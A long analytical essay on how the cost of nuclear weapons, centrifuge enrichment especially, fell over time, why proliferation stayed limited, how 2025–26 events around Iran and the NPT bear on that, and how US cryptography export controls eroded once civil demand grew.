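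About 73% of the Manhattan Project's total spending seems to have gone on construction and other one-off costs, and 27% on running the plants. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* divides the $20 billion spent by August 1945, in 1996 dollars, by the four bombs made by then, which gives an average of $5 billion each. That average is misleading because the plants already existed, so the next bomb would have cost far less.

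The United States went on to build roughly 70,000 bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Schwartz (1998), in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, puts American spending on plutonium, enriched uranium and other special materials between 1948 and 1996 at $165.5 billion, also in 1996 dollars, or about $2.4 million per bomb. This average probably understates how much material each bomb contained, because the government could reuse material from retired weapons, but it is still far below the wartime figure.

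Nuclear weapons became much cheaper for the United States to make in large numbers. This did little to help other countries, which had to pay for their own plants.

Later weapons programmes did not need as many kinds of plant, though. The Americans had paid for several ways of making fissile material because nobody knew which would work in time. Hanford, which accounted for about a fifth of the project's cost, supplied the plutonium for two of the first three bombs exploded. A country that knew this in advance could have built only one kind of plant.

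### K-25 and the small centrifuge plant

K-25, the most expensive plant in the project, covered 44 acres under one roof. It employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak, and in 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, it had capacity for only 20 weapons a year.

Scott Kemp, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, describes a much smaller alternative in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). By the 1960s, he writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year (quoted in Milan, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, 2025). The plant would use gas centrifuges, a different method of enrichment, and could run on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

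The two plants differ in size, so a fair comparison divides each one's construction cost by the number of weapons it could supply in a year. K-25 cost $458 million to build, or about $7.5 billion in 2014 dollars. It could supply 20 weapons a year, which works out to $375 million per weapon of annual capacity. The figure for Kemp's plant is $20 million per weapon of annual capacity, about a nineteenth as much.

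The least a newcomer had to spend on a plant fell much further, from something like $7.5 billion to perhaps $20 million, or by a factor of 375. A newcomer could not have started with a twentieth of K-25 for $375 million, because a plant of that type had to be very large to run economically.

### What American officials expected in the 1960s

By 1960, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American weapons programme, was worried about gas centrifuges. It had Union Carbide, which operated the Oak Ridge plants, estimate how long other countries would need to make a weapon with them. *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (National Security Archive, 2012) describes the results.

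In 1960 the company's analysts thought that an industrial country such as Sweden would need about 5 years, and one with limited industry, such as Brazil, about 6.5. A country with hardly any industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about 8 years and help from a more advanced country. In 1964 they expected the first two groups to take 8 or 9 years if they knew nothing of American work on centrifuges, and thought the third group could not develop the machines alone.

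In *Nth Power Evaluation*, Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964) estimated that a plant for at least one weapon a year would cost $43.5 million to build and $4.5 million a year to run. They expected this to be a heavy burden for a country with little industry, which would have to be "highly motivated" to try. But they thought better centrifuges, perhaps available in 5 to 10 years, might cut the cost by as much as 75%.

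The table converts these estimates to 2014 dollars, using consumer prices, and sets them beside the other two.

| Plant | Cost to build | Weapons a year | Cost per weapon of annual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, 1945 | $7.5 billion | 20 | $375 million |
| Centrifuge plant, 1964 estimate | $330 million | 1 | $330 million |
| The same with better centrifuges | $83 million or more | 1 | $83 million or more |
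| Centrifuge plant, Kemp's estimate for 2014 | $20 million or more | 1 | $20 million or more |

In the 1964 estimate, the cost per weapon of annual capacity was hardly lower than K-25's, but the entry cost had already fallen by a factor of more than 20. Centrifuges first allowed a country to build a small plant without paying a ruinous price for each bomb's worth of uranium. Plants became much cheaper relative to their capacity only later.

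General Electric also estimated in 1960 that the United States could build a full-size centrifuge plant within about five years, and that its uranium would cost roughly as much as uranium from the existing plants. Centrifuges therefore offered little saving yet to a country that already had huge plants.

### How far to trust the comparison

K-25 probably cost more than its method required. The Americans built the plant in a hurry during a war, before anyone had made the method work on a large scale, and they were willing to pay for speed. The construction workforce reached almost 20,000 in April 1944, according to the historian Stan Norris, who commented on Wellerstein's *Inside K-25* (2013). A second plant of the same kind, built in peacetime, should have cost less.

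K-25 also started late and did only part of the enrichment during the war, and Y-12 finished the work. The capacity of 20 weapons a year is therefore what the plant could do after its operators had improved it, and the $458 million may leave out some of what they spent on those improvements. That omission would make the cost look too low, the opposite of the first error.

Kemp's lowest figure, $20 million, covers only a working plant. A real programme would also have to pay for years of development, failed machines, uranium and the weapon itself. The 1964 estimate includes the buildings needed to prepare the uranium and turn it into finished metal parts, so some of the apparent fall between 1964 and 2014 may come from this difference in coverage. The quantity of uranium counted as "one weapon" may also differ between the sources.

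In 2018 the US Department of Energy expected to spend between $3.1 billion and $11.3 billion on a new military enrichment plant of small capacity, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *International Panel on Fissile Materials* (2018). That is at least 155 times Kemp's figure of $20 million. The two plants are not directly comparable, because the American one would have been larger and would have had to meet American safety and security rules. Still, the estimate shows that not every government would pay as little as $20 million.

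If the true cost were ten times Kemp's figure, the cost per weapon of annual capacity would be $200 million, a little over half of K-25's. The entry cost would still have fallen by a factor of nearly 40. The fall in entry cost is therefore the more certain result, and it matters more to a country that wants its first few bombs.

### Why enrichment became cheaper

The Manhattan Project's managers gave up on centrifuges because the machines kept breaking down. The Soviet Union solved this problem after the war with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. One of them, Gernot Zippe, went home in the 1950s and told American officials about the work in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission then hired him to repeat it at the University of Virginia. By Kemp's account, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people later got a set of centrifuges working together within 15 months.

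West German and Dutch researchers were developing centrifuges to make fuel for power reactors without depending on American suppliers. They did not keep their work secret, and American officials asked both governments to classify it. In the 1970s West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain began enriching uranium on an industrial scale through a joint company, Urenco, which sells to reactor operators.

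The United States moved in the same direction more slowly. President Carter announced in 1977 that the Department of Energy would build a centrifuge plant instead of adding to an older one. *Benefits and Risks*, a report by congressional auditors, gives the difficulty of finding enough electricity for the older method as one reason. By then the Americans had been using that method for more than thirty years and had built two more large sites for it, but it still needed a lot of electricity.

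Wright's law therefore explains little of the fall, which came mainly from a change of method, as when the transistor replaced the vacuum tube.

Small enrichment plants still cannot match large ones on price. According to an article from the Arms Control Association, using a small national plant instead of buying enrichment on the world market adds only about 2% to the cost of electricity from a new nuclear power station, though this estimate has wide margins of error. A government that wants its own plant for other reasons can easily afford the extra cost.

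### Does this count against the low-demand argument?

People who expect every useful technology to become cheap can reasonably cite the centrifuge as support. Very few governments buy nuclear weapons, yet the centrifuge made the most expensive step in producing one affordable for a fairly poor country. A forecast made in 1945 from the number of buyers alone would not have predicted this.

A supporter of the low-demand argument can answer that enriched uranium has many more buyers than bombs do. Hundreds of power reactors use it, though at a lower level of enrichment than weapons need, and the same kind of machine can produce both levels. On this view, the argument is right but should have been applied to each component rather than to the whole weapon. Enriched uranium got cheaper because it has a civil market, and missile makers benefit in the same way from chips that other customers have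 paid for.

The order of events makes this answer less convincing. Zippe's centrifuge came out of a Soviet government programme before there was much of a civil market for enrichment. Kemp thinks nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. If that machine was good enough, civil sales in the 1970s came too late to be the original cause. Kemp concludes that policy should concentrate on why states want the bomb.

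Even before there were any civil sales, the prospect of them gave the Germans and Dutch a reason to work on centrifuges. Later, the sales paid for better machines. They also put designs, suppliers and trained people outside the weapons programmes, where A.Q. Khan found the plans he took to Pakistan. It is unclear whether, without reactors, other governments would have ignored the Soviet centrifuge or developed it anyway for weapons.

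Cheaper enrichment cuts the cost of a whole weapons programme by less than it cuts the cost of fissile material. If fissile material takes 84% of the budget, the share spent at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and its cost falls by 95%, the total falls by about 80%. Even free fissile material would save only about another 4% of the original budget. Most of the remainder would go on design, metalwork and testing, which depend on skilled people. Centrifuges do not reduce those costs, though a newcomer can probably do the work for less than Los Alamos did because much of the basic physics is now public.

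### Were the early bombs good value?

Katja Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, compared the cost of early nuclear weapons with the cost of TNT for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to help forecast AI. Grace estimated that one more nuclear weapon with the power of 200,000 tons of TNT cost about $25 million. The same amount of TNT cost about $21 million, so the bomb was slightly worse value, even without counting development costs.

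Grace warns that the comparison is rough. It leaves out the casings and other parts of conventional bombs, and some conventional explosives gave more power for the money than TNT. It also leaves out delivery, where the atomic bomb had its great advantage. One aircraft could carry the bomb, while 200,000 tons of TNT would have needed a vast number of flights. The aircraft and crews cost much more than the explosives.

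Later warheads were probably better value, because materials cost only $2.4 million per bomb on average. President Eisenhower's government thought so, and wanted a "bigger bang for a buck". The American stockpile grew from about 1,400 bombs when he took office in 1953 to more than 24,000 when he left in 1961.

The US Army found in war games that fighting an enemy who also had nuclear weapons would cost more than fighting a conventional war, according to Schwartz. Each nuclear strike could kill or injure thousands of soldiers, so the army would need large reserves and many more medical staff. The early weapons also needed large crews.

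### The cost of a whole arsenal

Schwartz and his colleagues put US spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 at almost $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. Special materials made up about 3% of the total. About 86% went on the missiles, bombers and submarines that carry the weapons, on defences, and on the systems for aiming and controlling the weapons. The largest uncertainty is how much of the ordinary armed forces' budget to count, and Schwartz considers the total a minimum.

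Current plans show a similar pattern. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on spending, estimates in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) that American nuclear forces will cost $946 billion over the decade, up from $756 billion in its ten-year estimate two years earlier.

| Purpose | Cost, 2025 to 2034 |
|---|---|
| Operating and maintaining the forces | $357 billion |
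| New missiles, submarines and aircraft, and work on their warheads | $309 billion |
| New command, communications and early-warning equipment | $79 billion |
| New laboratories and factories for warheads | $72 billion |
| Allowance for overruns | $129 billion |

Without the allowance for overruns, the total is $817 billion. The Department of Energy, which looks after the warheads and develops submarine reactors, accounts for 30% of that, and the Department of Defense accounts for the rest. The estimate does not include the full rise in the cost of Sentinel, a new land-based missile, or the cost of cleaning up old weapons factories. In 1998 Schwartz expected the clean-up to cost about as much as making the weapons had.

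Some of this money pays for safety, particularly for preventing anyone from firing a weapon without a valid order. Upkeep is expensive too. Even at its original $4.5 billion a year, the programme that replaced nuclear tests cost more than research, development and testing during the Cold War, which averaged $3.6 billion a year by Schwartz's count, when the laboratories were constantly designing and testing new warheads.

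A new nuclear state would not have to buy all this. It could start with a few bombs, carried by aircraft it already owned, and accept that an enemy might destroy them on the ground. The United States spends so much because it wants weapons that can survive an attack, reach any target and remain under the president's control at all times. Its arsenal has not become cheaper, even though the explosives have, because it has kept adding requirements, like the air force that spends its savings on a better fighter.

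### New plutonium plants

Civil buyers have supported plutonium production far less than uranium enrichment. The United States is now rebuilding its ability to make pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. Los Alamos finished the first pit fit for use in the new W87-1 warhead in October 2024, according to Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*. The government wants to make at least 80 pits a year, and Defense Daily's *NNSA No. 2 Committed To A “Two-Site Solution” For Pits* reports that 50 or more of these should come from a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

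In October 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration set a $23.5 billion budget for that plant's main building, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). At 50 pits a year, this is $470 million for each pit of annual capacity, or somewhat more than $300 million in 2014 dollars, not far below K-25's $375 million. But unlike K-25, the new plant won't produce fissile material; it will only shape plutonium that the country already has.

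A new uranium plant at Oak Ridge, meant to replace buildings that include one from 1945, has had similar trouble. GAO (2025) puts its cost at $10.35 billion, almost $4 billion more than planned. It should be fully working in 2034, eight years late. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that overruns on major weapons-building projects had more than doubled in two years, to $4.8 billion. It attributes the overruns to poor management by contractors, poor work by suppliers, and higher prices for equipment and materials.

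The full cost of making pits is still unknown. GAO reported that, as of April 2026, the agency had not produced an estimate of the programme's whole-life cost that met the auditors' standards. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana has asked whether the country needs two pit plants, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings*.

These plants fit the low-demand argument well. Their one customer wants a few dozen pits a year after decades of ordering almost none, and no civil firm has a reason to find a cheaper way to make pits. But the planned military enrichment plant would also have cost billions, even though enrichment has a large civil market. American safety rules, management and purchasing methods must therefore explain part of the expense. A government with looser rules and more modest demands might pay much less, so American budgets are a poor guide to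 what the next nuclear state would need to spend.

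## Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

Cheaper enrichment has not produced many more nuclear states, which suggests that cost is not the main thing keeping nuclear weapons rare. American officials had expected many more, as Yusuf (2009) recounts in *Predicting Proliferation*. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought many others might follow, because the cost of making nuclear weapons could fall "by a factor of 2 to 5". A month later Kennedy told a press conference that there might be 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s.

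The cost of a small enrichment plant fell by more than McNamara expected, but only China and Israel had joined the existing nuclear powers by 1973. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads and dismantled them in 1989. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any. Only ten countries have made nuclear weapons, and nine still have them.

Some people conclude that controls and political choice matter more than cost. Testing this requires knowing whether countries without nuclear weapons were unable to build them or chose not to.

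### Why the forecasts were wrong

Yusuf surveyed six decades of forecasts by American intelligence agencies and outside experts. Most overestimated how fast the bomb would spread, but the first big mistake was to underestimate it. Five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the CIA still thought that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

Yusuf thinks forecasters before 1964 paid too much attention to technology and too little to what governments wanted. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of industry and technical skill to list 12 countries that could make two to four plutonium weapons within five years. Of these, only France, China and India ever made any. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that year that "no country has resisted the temptation" once it was physically able to build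 a bomb.

Two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, took more account of motives. In 1962 they estimated when each of ten countries would be able to build a bomb and described each country's attitude to having one. The table compares their estimates, as Yusuf reports them, with what happened.

| Country | Able to build a bomb by | Attitude in 1962 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1957 | Against a national bomb | None |
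| India | 1963–65 | Creating an option, but mostly against | Test in 1974 |
| China | 1963–65 | In favour | Test in 1964 |
| West Germany | 1965 | In favour, through its allies | None |
| Italy | 1966 | Only through its allies | None |
| Japan | 1966 | Against | None |
| Israel | 1968–71 | Creating an option | Bomb in 1967 |
| Sweden | 1969 | Mostly against, but in dispute | None |
| Switzerland | 1970 | Mostly against, but in dispute | None |
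| Australia | 1971 | Uncertain | None |

The three countries that built a bomb were the one that openly wanted it and the two that were creating the option to build one. The dates by which countries were expected to be able to build a bomb predicted the outcome much less well. Canada could have built one before any of the others, and Italy and Japan were expected to be able to before Israel, but none of the three did. Ten countries is a small sample, though, and Beaton and Maddox did not interpret their evidence this way, since they expected India and Israel to keep refraining.

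Later forecasts that considered motives were not much better. In 1975, a year after India's test, the CIA named ten more countries with both the potential and the incentive to build nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Only Pakistan and South Africa built them. North Korea, the only other country to get the bomb after 1974, was not on the list. Even if choice explains who has the bomb, outsiders are not very good at predicting what a government will choose.

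### Guarantees, controls, threats and norms

In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who helps run a programme on nuclear weapons at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, gives four reasons why more states have not acquired the bomb: security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions or attack, and a norm against acquiring it.

All four are connected with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five that had already tested them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep them for now, but must not help others get them and must negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket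 fence, because it was more a signal than a barrier. France and China stayed out at first, as did several countries with active weapons programmes.

A country that trusts the United States to defend it has less need of its own bomb. A 1960 American intelligence estimate predicted that European allies would hold back as long as they believed in American protection. West Germany fits this prediction well, since it wanted some share in nuclear weapons in 1962 but ended up relying on its allies. But Britain and France built bombs while belonging to the same alliance, and Sweden and Switzerland built none despite belonging to no alliance. Protection may have been decisive in some countries, but it can't explain every country's choice.

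American pressure on friendly governments has also had mixed results. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, Cleary (2012) studied attempts to dissuade Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan from making nuclear fuel, and found that the United States had not been steadfast.

Export controls became much tighter after India's 1974 test, which India called a peaceful explosion. Supplier countries drew up a "trigger list" of equipment that they would sell only if the IAEA could inspect its use. They also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets guidelines for sensitive exports. The timing seems to support the view that export controls helped keep nuclear weapons rare. Seven countries built a nuclear explosive in the 29 years up to 1974, and only three have done so in the 52 years since.

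However, membership of the treaty also rose from 46 countries to 91 by 1975, and the United States renewed its promises to allies at about the same time, so the dates alone can't show which change mattered. Controls introduced in 1974 also can't explain why Canada had gone without a bomb since 1957.

Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Syria has no nuclear weapons, but Iraq continued its programme in secret after the raid, until UN inspectors dismantled it after the 1991 Gulf War. The United Nations has also imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, but they did not stop North Korea. Robichaud thinks the prospect of sanctions has deterred other countries. This is plausible but very hard to check, because a government that never starts a weapons programme leaves little evidence of its reasons.

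He thinks the norm against nuclear weapons may matter most. Almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean have signed a separate agreement to keep their region free of nuclear weapons. South Africa even gave up bombs it had made, although by 1989 it also faced fewer foreign threats and the approaching end of white rule. This explanation is hard to test because a country with no use for a bomb behaves the same way as one that thinks having a bomb is wrong.

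### Countries that had the means and stopped

Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons, while Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada and Sweden, which are richer and more industrialised, do not. This is the best evidence that choice, rather than price or technical difficulty, decides which countries have the bomb. Martin, Tirone and Doyle count more than 20 countries without the bomb that have the nuclear energy programmes, factories and engineers to start work on one, in *Trump's war with Iran may be ushering in a new nuclear age*.

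Civil nuclear power gives a country trained people and some of the equipment needed for a bomb. Even so, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) reports that these programs rarely lead to attempts to get one, counting failed attempts as well as successful ones.

This evidence covers only a few dozen countries. Most other governments have never tried to build a bomb, and some of the poorest probably could not. The evidence also doesn't show whether countries that stopped early would have succeeded, and making fissile material is only part of the work.

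A government that can afford a bomb may still decide against building one because of the cost, preferring to spend the money on aircraft or hospitals. Robichaud describes the decision as a weighing of costs and benefits, in which sanctions and lost trade count as costs. The examples of Germany and Japan rule out only the simpler claim that countries lack the bomb because they can't pay for it.

### Kemp's centrifuge histories

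Kemp's study of centrifuges is the most direct evidence of what countries could do. He examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British studies. He and his colleagues also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports. Australia's programme, for example, began with one chemical engineer and one mechanical engineer, and had at most six researchers in its first three years. Kemp thinks many or most of today's developing countries could muster similar resources. Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, gives a slightly different count in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear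 Proliferation*, with 13 of the twenty countries managing without outside help.

Kemp argues that the basic centrifuge has hardly changed since the 1960s, while ordinary engineering has improved everywhere. He dates the end of the technical barrier to the 1970s and 1980s. A country that makes its own parts doesn't need to import anything on a control list, and other governments may never notice a small plant.

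Most of the countries that could enrich uranium, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp thinks many were content to know they could build one if they had to. Because they faced no serious threat to their security, they valued good relations with the United States and its allies more than a weapon.

He wants policy to address motives. If a country wants the bomb because it fears an enemy, he would reduce the threat. He considers prestige a harder motive to deal with, and thinks other countries should try to make leaders who seek the bomb more likely to be vilified than admired. He compares this to the stigma attached to chemical weapons.

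Kemp would still keep export controls. They make it harder to build advanced centrifuges or to get fissile material in other ways, and they force a country to solve its own engineering problems, which takes time.

### The countries that wanted the bomb most

One serious objection is that the countries that found centrifuges easy to make were often not the ones that wanted nuclear weapons. According to *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. If so, it hardly matters that export controls would not have stopped Italy, because the controls need to stop countries with weaker industries and stronger motives.

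A.Q. Khan's career shows that state controls on nuclear technology leaked. After taking centrifuge plans to Pakistan, he set up a network of foreign suppliers for its enrichment plant. He later sold equipment to other countries, and in February 2004 he admitted supplying Iran, according to CNN's *Iran's Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts* (2026). The National Security Archive says Western governments had had an understanding since 1960 to keep centrifuge work secret, but it failed to stop him.

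Several governments took the risk of buying centrifuges on the black market, which is strange if centrifuges are as easy to make as Kemp thinks. One answer is that a country may buy what it could eventually make, because buying is quicker. The purchases therefore show that these countries wanted centrifuges sooner, but not whether they would have failed to make their own.

Libya failed even with Khan's help. Kemp accepts this case and possibly Iraq's, but blames the way these states ran their research more than a lack of parts. He also accepts that controls can make such weaknesses worse. It remains disputed whether the next country to try will be more like Libya or Sweden, and averages over twenty countries can't settle that.

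Delay also matters because a government's motives can change while its engineers are still struggling. Jenkins counts nine countries known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the treaty. By his account, all but Iraq and Syria chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a bomb. His count seems to leave out North Korea, which secretly extracted plutonium as a member and later left the treaty. Even so, if controls gave the seven that stopped a few more years to change their minds, both controls and choice helped prevent them from building a bomb.

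### Iran after the strikes

Iran is the hardest case to assign to one explanation. It had Khan's equipment, and in 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at its Natanz plant, but more than twenty years later it still had no known bomb. In that time it suspended and restarted enrichment, faced sanctions and negotiated with other governments, so the delay has several possible causes. Robichaud thinks Iran might already have built a bomb if it had been more patient and kept to civil work for longer.

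Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it on 28 February 2026. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% just before the first strikes. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Most civil power reactors use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and a weapon usually needs about 90%. Going from 60% to 90% takes much less work than reaching 60%.

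Nobody outside Iran can say where this uranium is now. The agency's figure for the stockpile still dates from 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that on 16 November 2026 Iran announced it would keep inspectors out of the bombed sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. A day earlier, a former adviser to the supreme leader had said that Iran might enrich uranium to 90% for "propulsion systems". The adviser's statement was not an official decision, and there is no verified evidence that Iran has moved towards a bomb since inspectors lost access.

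By 2025 Iran had done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. It would still have had to make a working weapon, but a shortage of enriched uranium no longer explains why it had not. Alexandra Bell, who heads the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks Iran had not yet decided to build a bomb and worries that the attacks may have pushed it into doing so, according to a CNBC story in Formosa Deportiva's *Nukes all around?* (2026).

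The strikes therefore suggest that force is a poor substitute for other controls. They damaged the plants at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and may have delayed Iran by years. But they also left the IAEA unable to monitor the uranium and gave Iran a stronger reason to want a deterrent. If Kemp is right that a small centrifuge plant is very hard to find, the unmonitored uranium is the greater danger. However, any government now considering a secret programme has seen that the programme might provoke a war before it produces a bomb.

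### The 2026 treaty conference

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the treaty, and for the third time in a row failed to agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the argument over one paragraph. The United States insisted on wording that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer included a condemnation of the attacks on its nuclear sites.

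The five recognised nuclear states also worked together to remove specific disarmament promises. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure partly on their unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. This matters for the norm because other countries give up the bomb under the treaty in return for a promise to disarm, which the nuclear states seem in no hurry to keep. The treaty's next review is in 2031.

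Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who chaired the conference, called a third failure to agree on a document "disastrous". But in Panda, Reif and colleagues (2026), *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?*, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment describes the treaty as "not broken, but bent". Panda's view is easier to defend for now, because the failure releases no country from its obligations. Several members leaving the treaty would be much stronger evidence that the norm was collapsing.

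However, governments are talking about nuclear weapons more openly. Grossi told Martin and colleagues that acquiring such weapons is "openly discussed, even in countries that have pledged never to possess them".

### Allies that doubt American protection

Much of this talk comes from American allies. The 2026 American defence strategy no longer mentions "extended deterrence", the promise to protect allies with American nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026) lists a survey in South Korea that found a majority in favour of having nuclear weapons, amid doubts about American protection. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has been reluctant to rule out revising its non-nuclear principles.

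The CNBC story describes similar worries in Europe. In March 2026 France announced its first increase in warheads since 1992 and offered to extend its nuclear protection to other European countries. Nine have joined the scheme, including Germany and Greece. Finland and Lithuania have moved closer to letting allies station nuclear weapons on their soil. None of the non-nuclear states among these countries has decided to build a bomb.

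This is roughly what one would expect if security guarantees had been holding these countries back. They had the money and the engineers all along, but their confidence in the United States has changed. The European response also suggests that a country losing one protector may look for another before it considers building its own bomb. South Korea and Japan are a harder test because they have no obvious second protector.

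Export controls look weaker than they did, because they depend on suppliers being willing to apply them. In the summer of 2026 the United States opened talks on enrichment and reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used fuel) in South Korea. It also signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that reportedly could lead to enrichment there. Both programmes would be civil, but they would bring two more countries closer to being able to make fissile material.

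Nuclear weapons protect states less reliably than some commentators conclude from recent wars, and trying to build them is risky. Outlook India's *US-Israel War On Iran* contrasts Libya, Ukraine and Iran, which were all attacked without nuclear weapons, with North Korea, which has them and has survived. But India and Pakistan both have the bomb, and they exchanged airstrikes in 2025. North Korea also had to get through the years before its bomb was ready, the stage at which Israel attacked Iraq and Syria.

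Warnings that nuclear weapons would soon spread to many more states have often been wrong. *Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) argues that American experts and officials have long shared one view of nuclear history, which limits the futures and policies they can imagine. That is a good reason to be sceptical of the latest warnings. But the forecasters of the 1960s were wrong about West Germany and Japan partly because the United States continued to protect them, and those two countries can no longer take that protection for granted.

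## What happened when controlled technologies found civil buyers

Nuclear weapons have never had civil buyers, although enriched uranium has, so they can't show what happens to a restriction once ordinary customers want the restricted product. Cryptography, computer chips, fast computers, night-vision equipment and small drones are better test cases, because governments tried to restrict each of them in some form and civil demand grew for most. If the low-demand argument is right, prices should have fallen and controls weakened where civil buyers arrived in large numbers, but not elsewhere.

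### Cryptography

Cryptography scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armed forces, spies and diplomats, and it was expensive. In 1943 the US Navy paid about $50,000, or roughly $1 million today, for each of the machines it used to break German naval codes. After the war, developing and testing a serious cipher required special hardware or a mainframe computer costing millions. The National Security Agency (NSA), set up in 1952 to intercept foreign communications and protect those of the United States, could afford both. American law also treated cipher equipment as a weapon, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department.

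The older methods also required sender and receiver to share a secret key before they could exchange a message. An embassy could arrange this by courier, but a shop could not do so for a million customers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way round this problem. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised the best-known working version, called RSA after their initials.

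In RSA, each user has a public key, which anyone may use to lock a message, and a private key, which unlocks it. The public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find those two primes can work out the private key. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes some trial and error. Nobody knew a practical way to find the primes when the product was hundreds of digits long.

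Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography a few years before American researchers did, but the agency kept it secret until 1997. The secrecy achieved very little, because the Americans made the discovery independently. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the main American engineering society that publishing cryptography research might break the arms export law. Researchers at MIT stopped sending out copies of their paper on public-key cryptography for some months, then resumed.

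Anyone could read how RSA worked by 1978, but for more than a decade hardly anyone used it. Consumers did not own computers fast enough to run it comfortably until the early 1990s, and the company that sold it nearly went bankrupt in the meantime. This is a fairly clear case of price holding back a technology after the know-how had become public. Low demand may also have contributed, since few people in 1980 had a computer connected to anyone else's and so had little to encrypt.

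In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP that encrypted email on a personal computer. To save computing time, it encrypted each message with a fast conventional cipher and used RSA only to encrypt that cipher's short key. Copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for illegal export for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

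Software companies could not ignore the rules as easily as Zimmermann's users did. From 1992 they could export mass-market encryption fairly freely, but only with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message in eight days by trying possible keys on computers available to him at work. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to break. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke one in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

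Cheaper computing therefore undermined the policy by letting ordinary people run strong ciphers and by making the weak ones that companies were allowed to export almost worthless. The government first tried a compromise, the Clipper chip of 1993, which offered strong encryption but left officials with a copy of the key. Hardly anyone wanted to buy it. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Department's less strict list, and in January 2000 new rules let companies export consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review.

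Cheap computers were only part of the reason the United States loosened its export controls on encryption. American firms were losing sales to foreign ones, and a 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. That year a panel of federal judges found that the licensing rules violated free speech, although their court later agreed to rehear the case. Online shopping also needed strong encryption, so keeping the controls would have hurt a growing industry.

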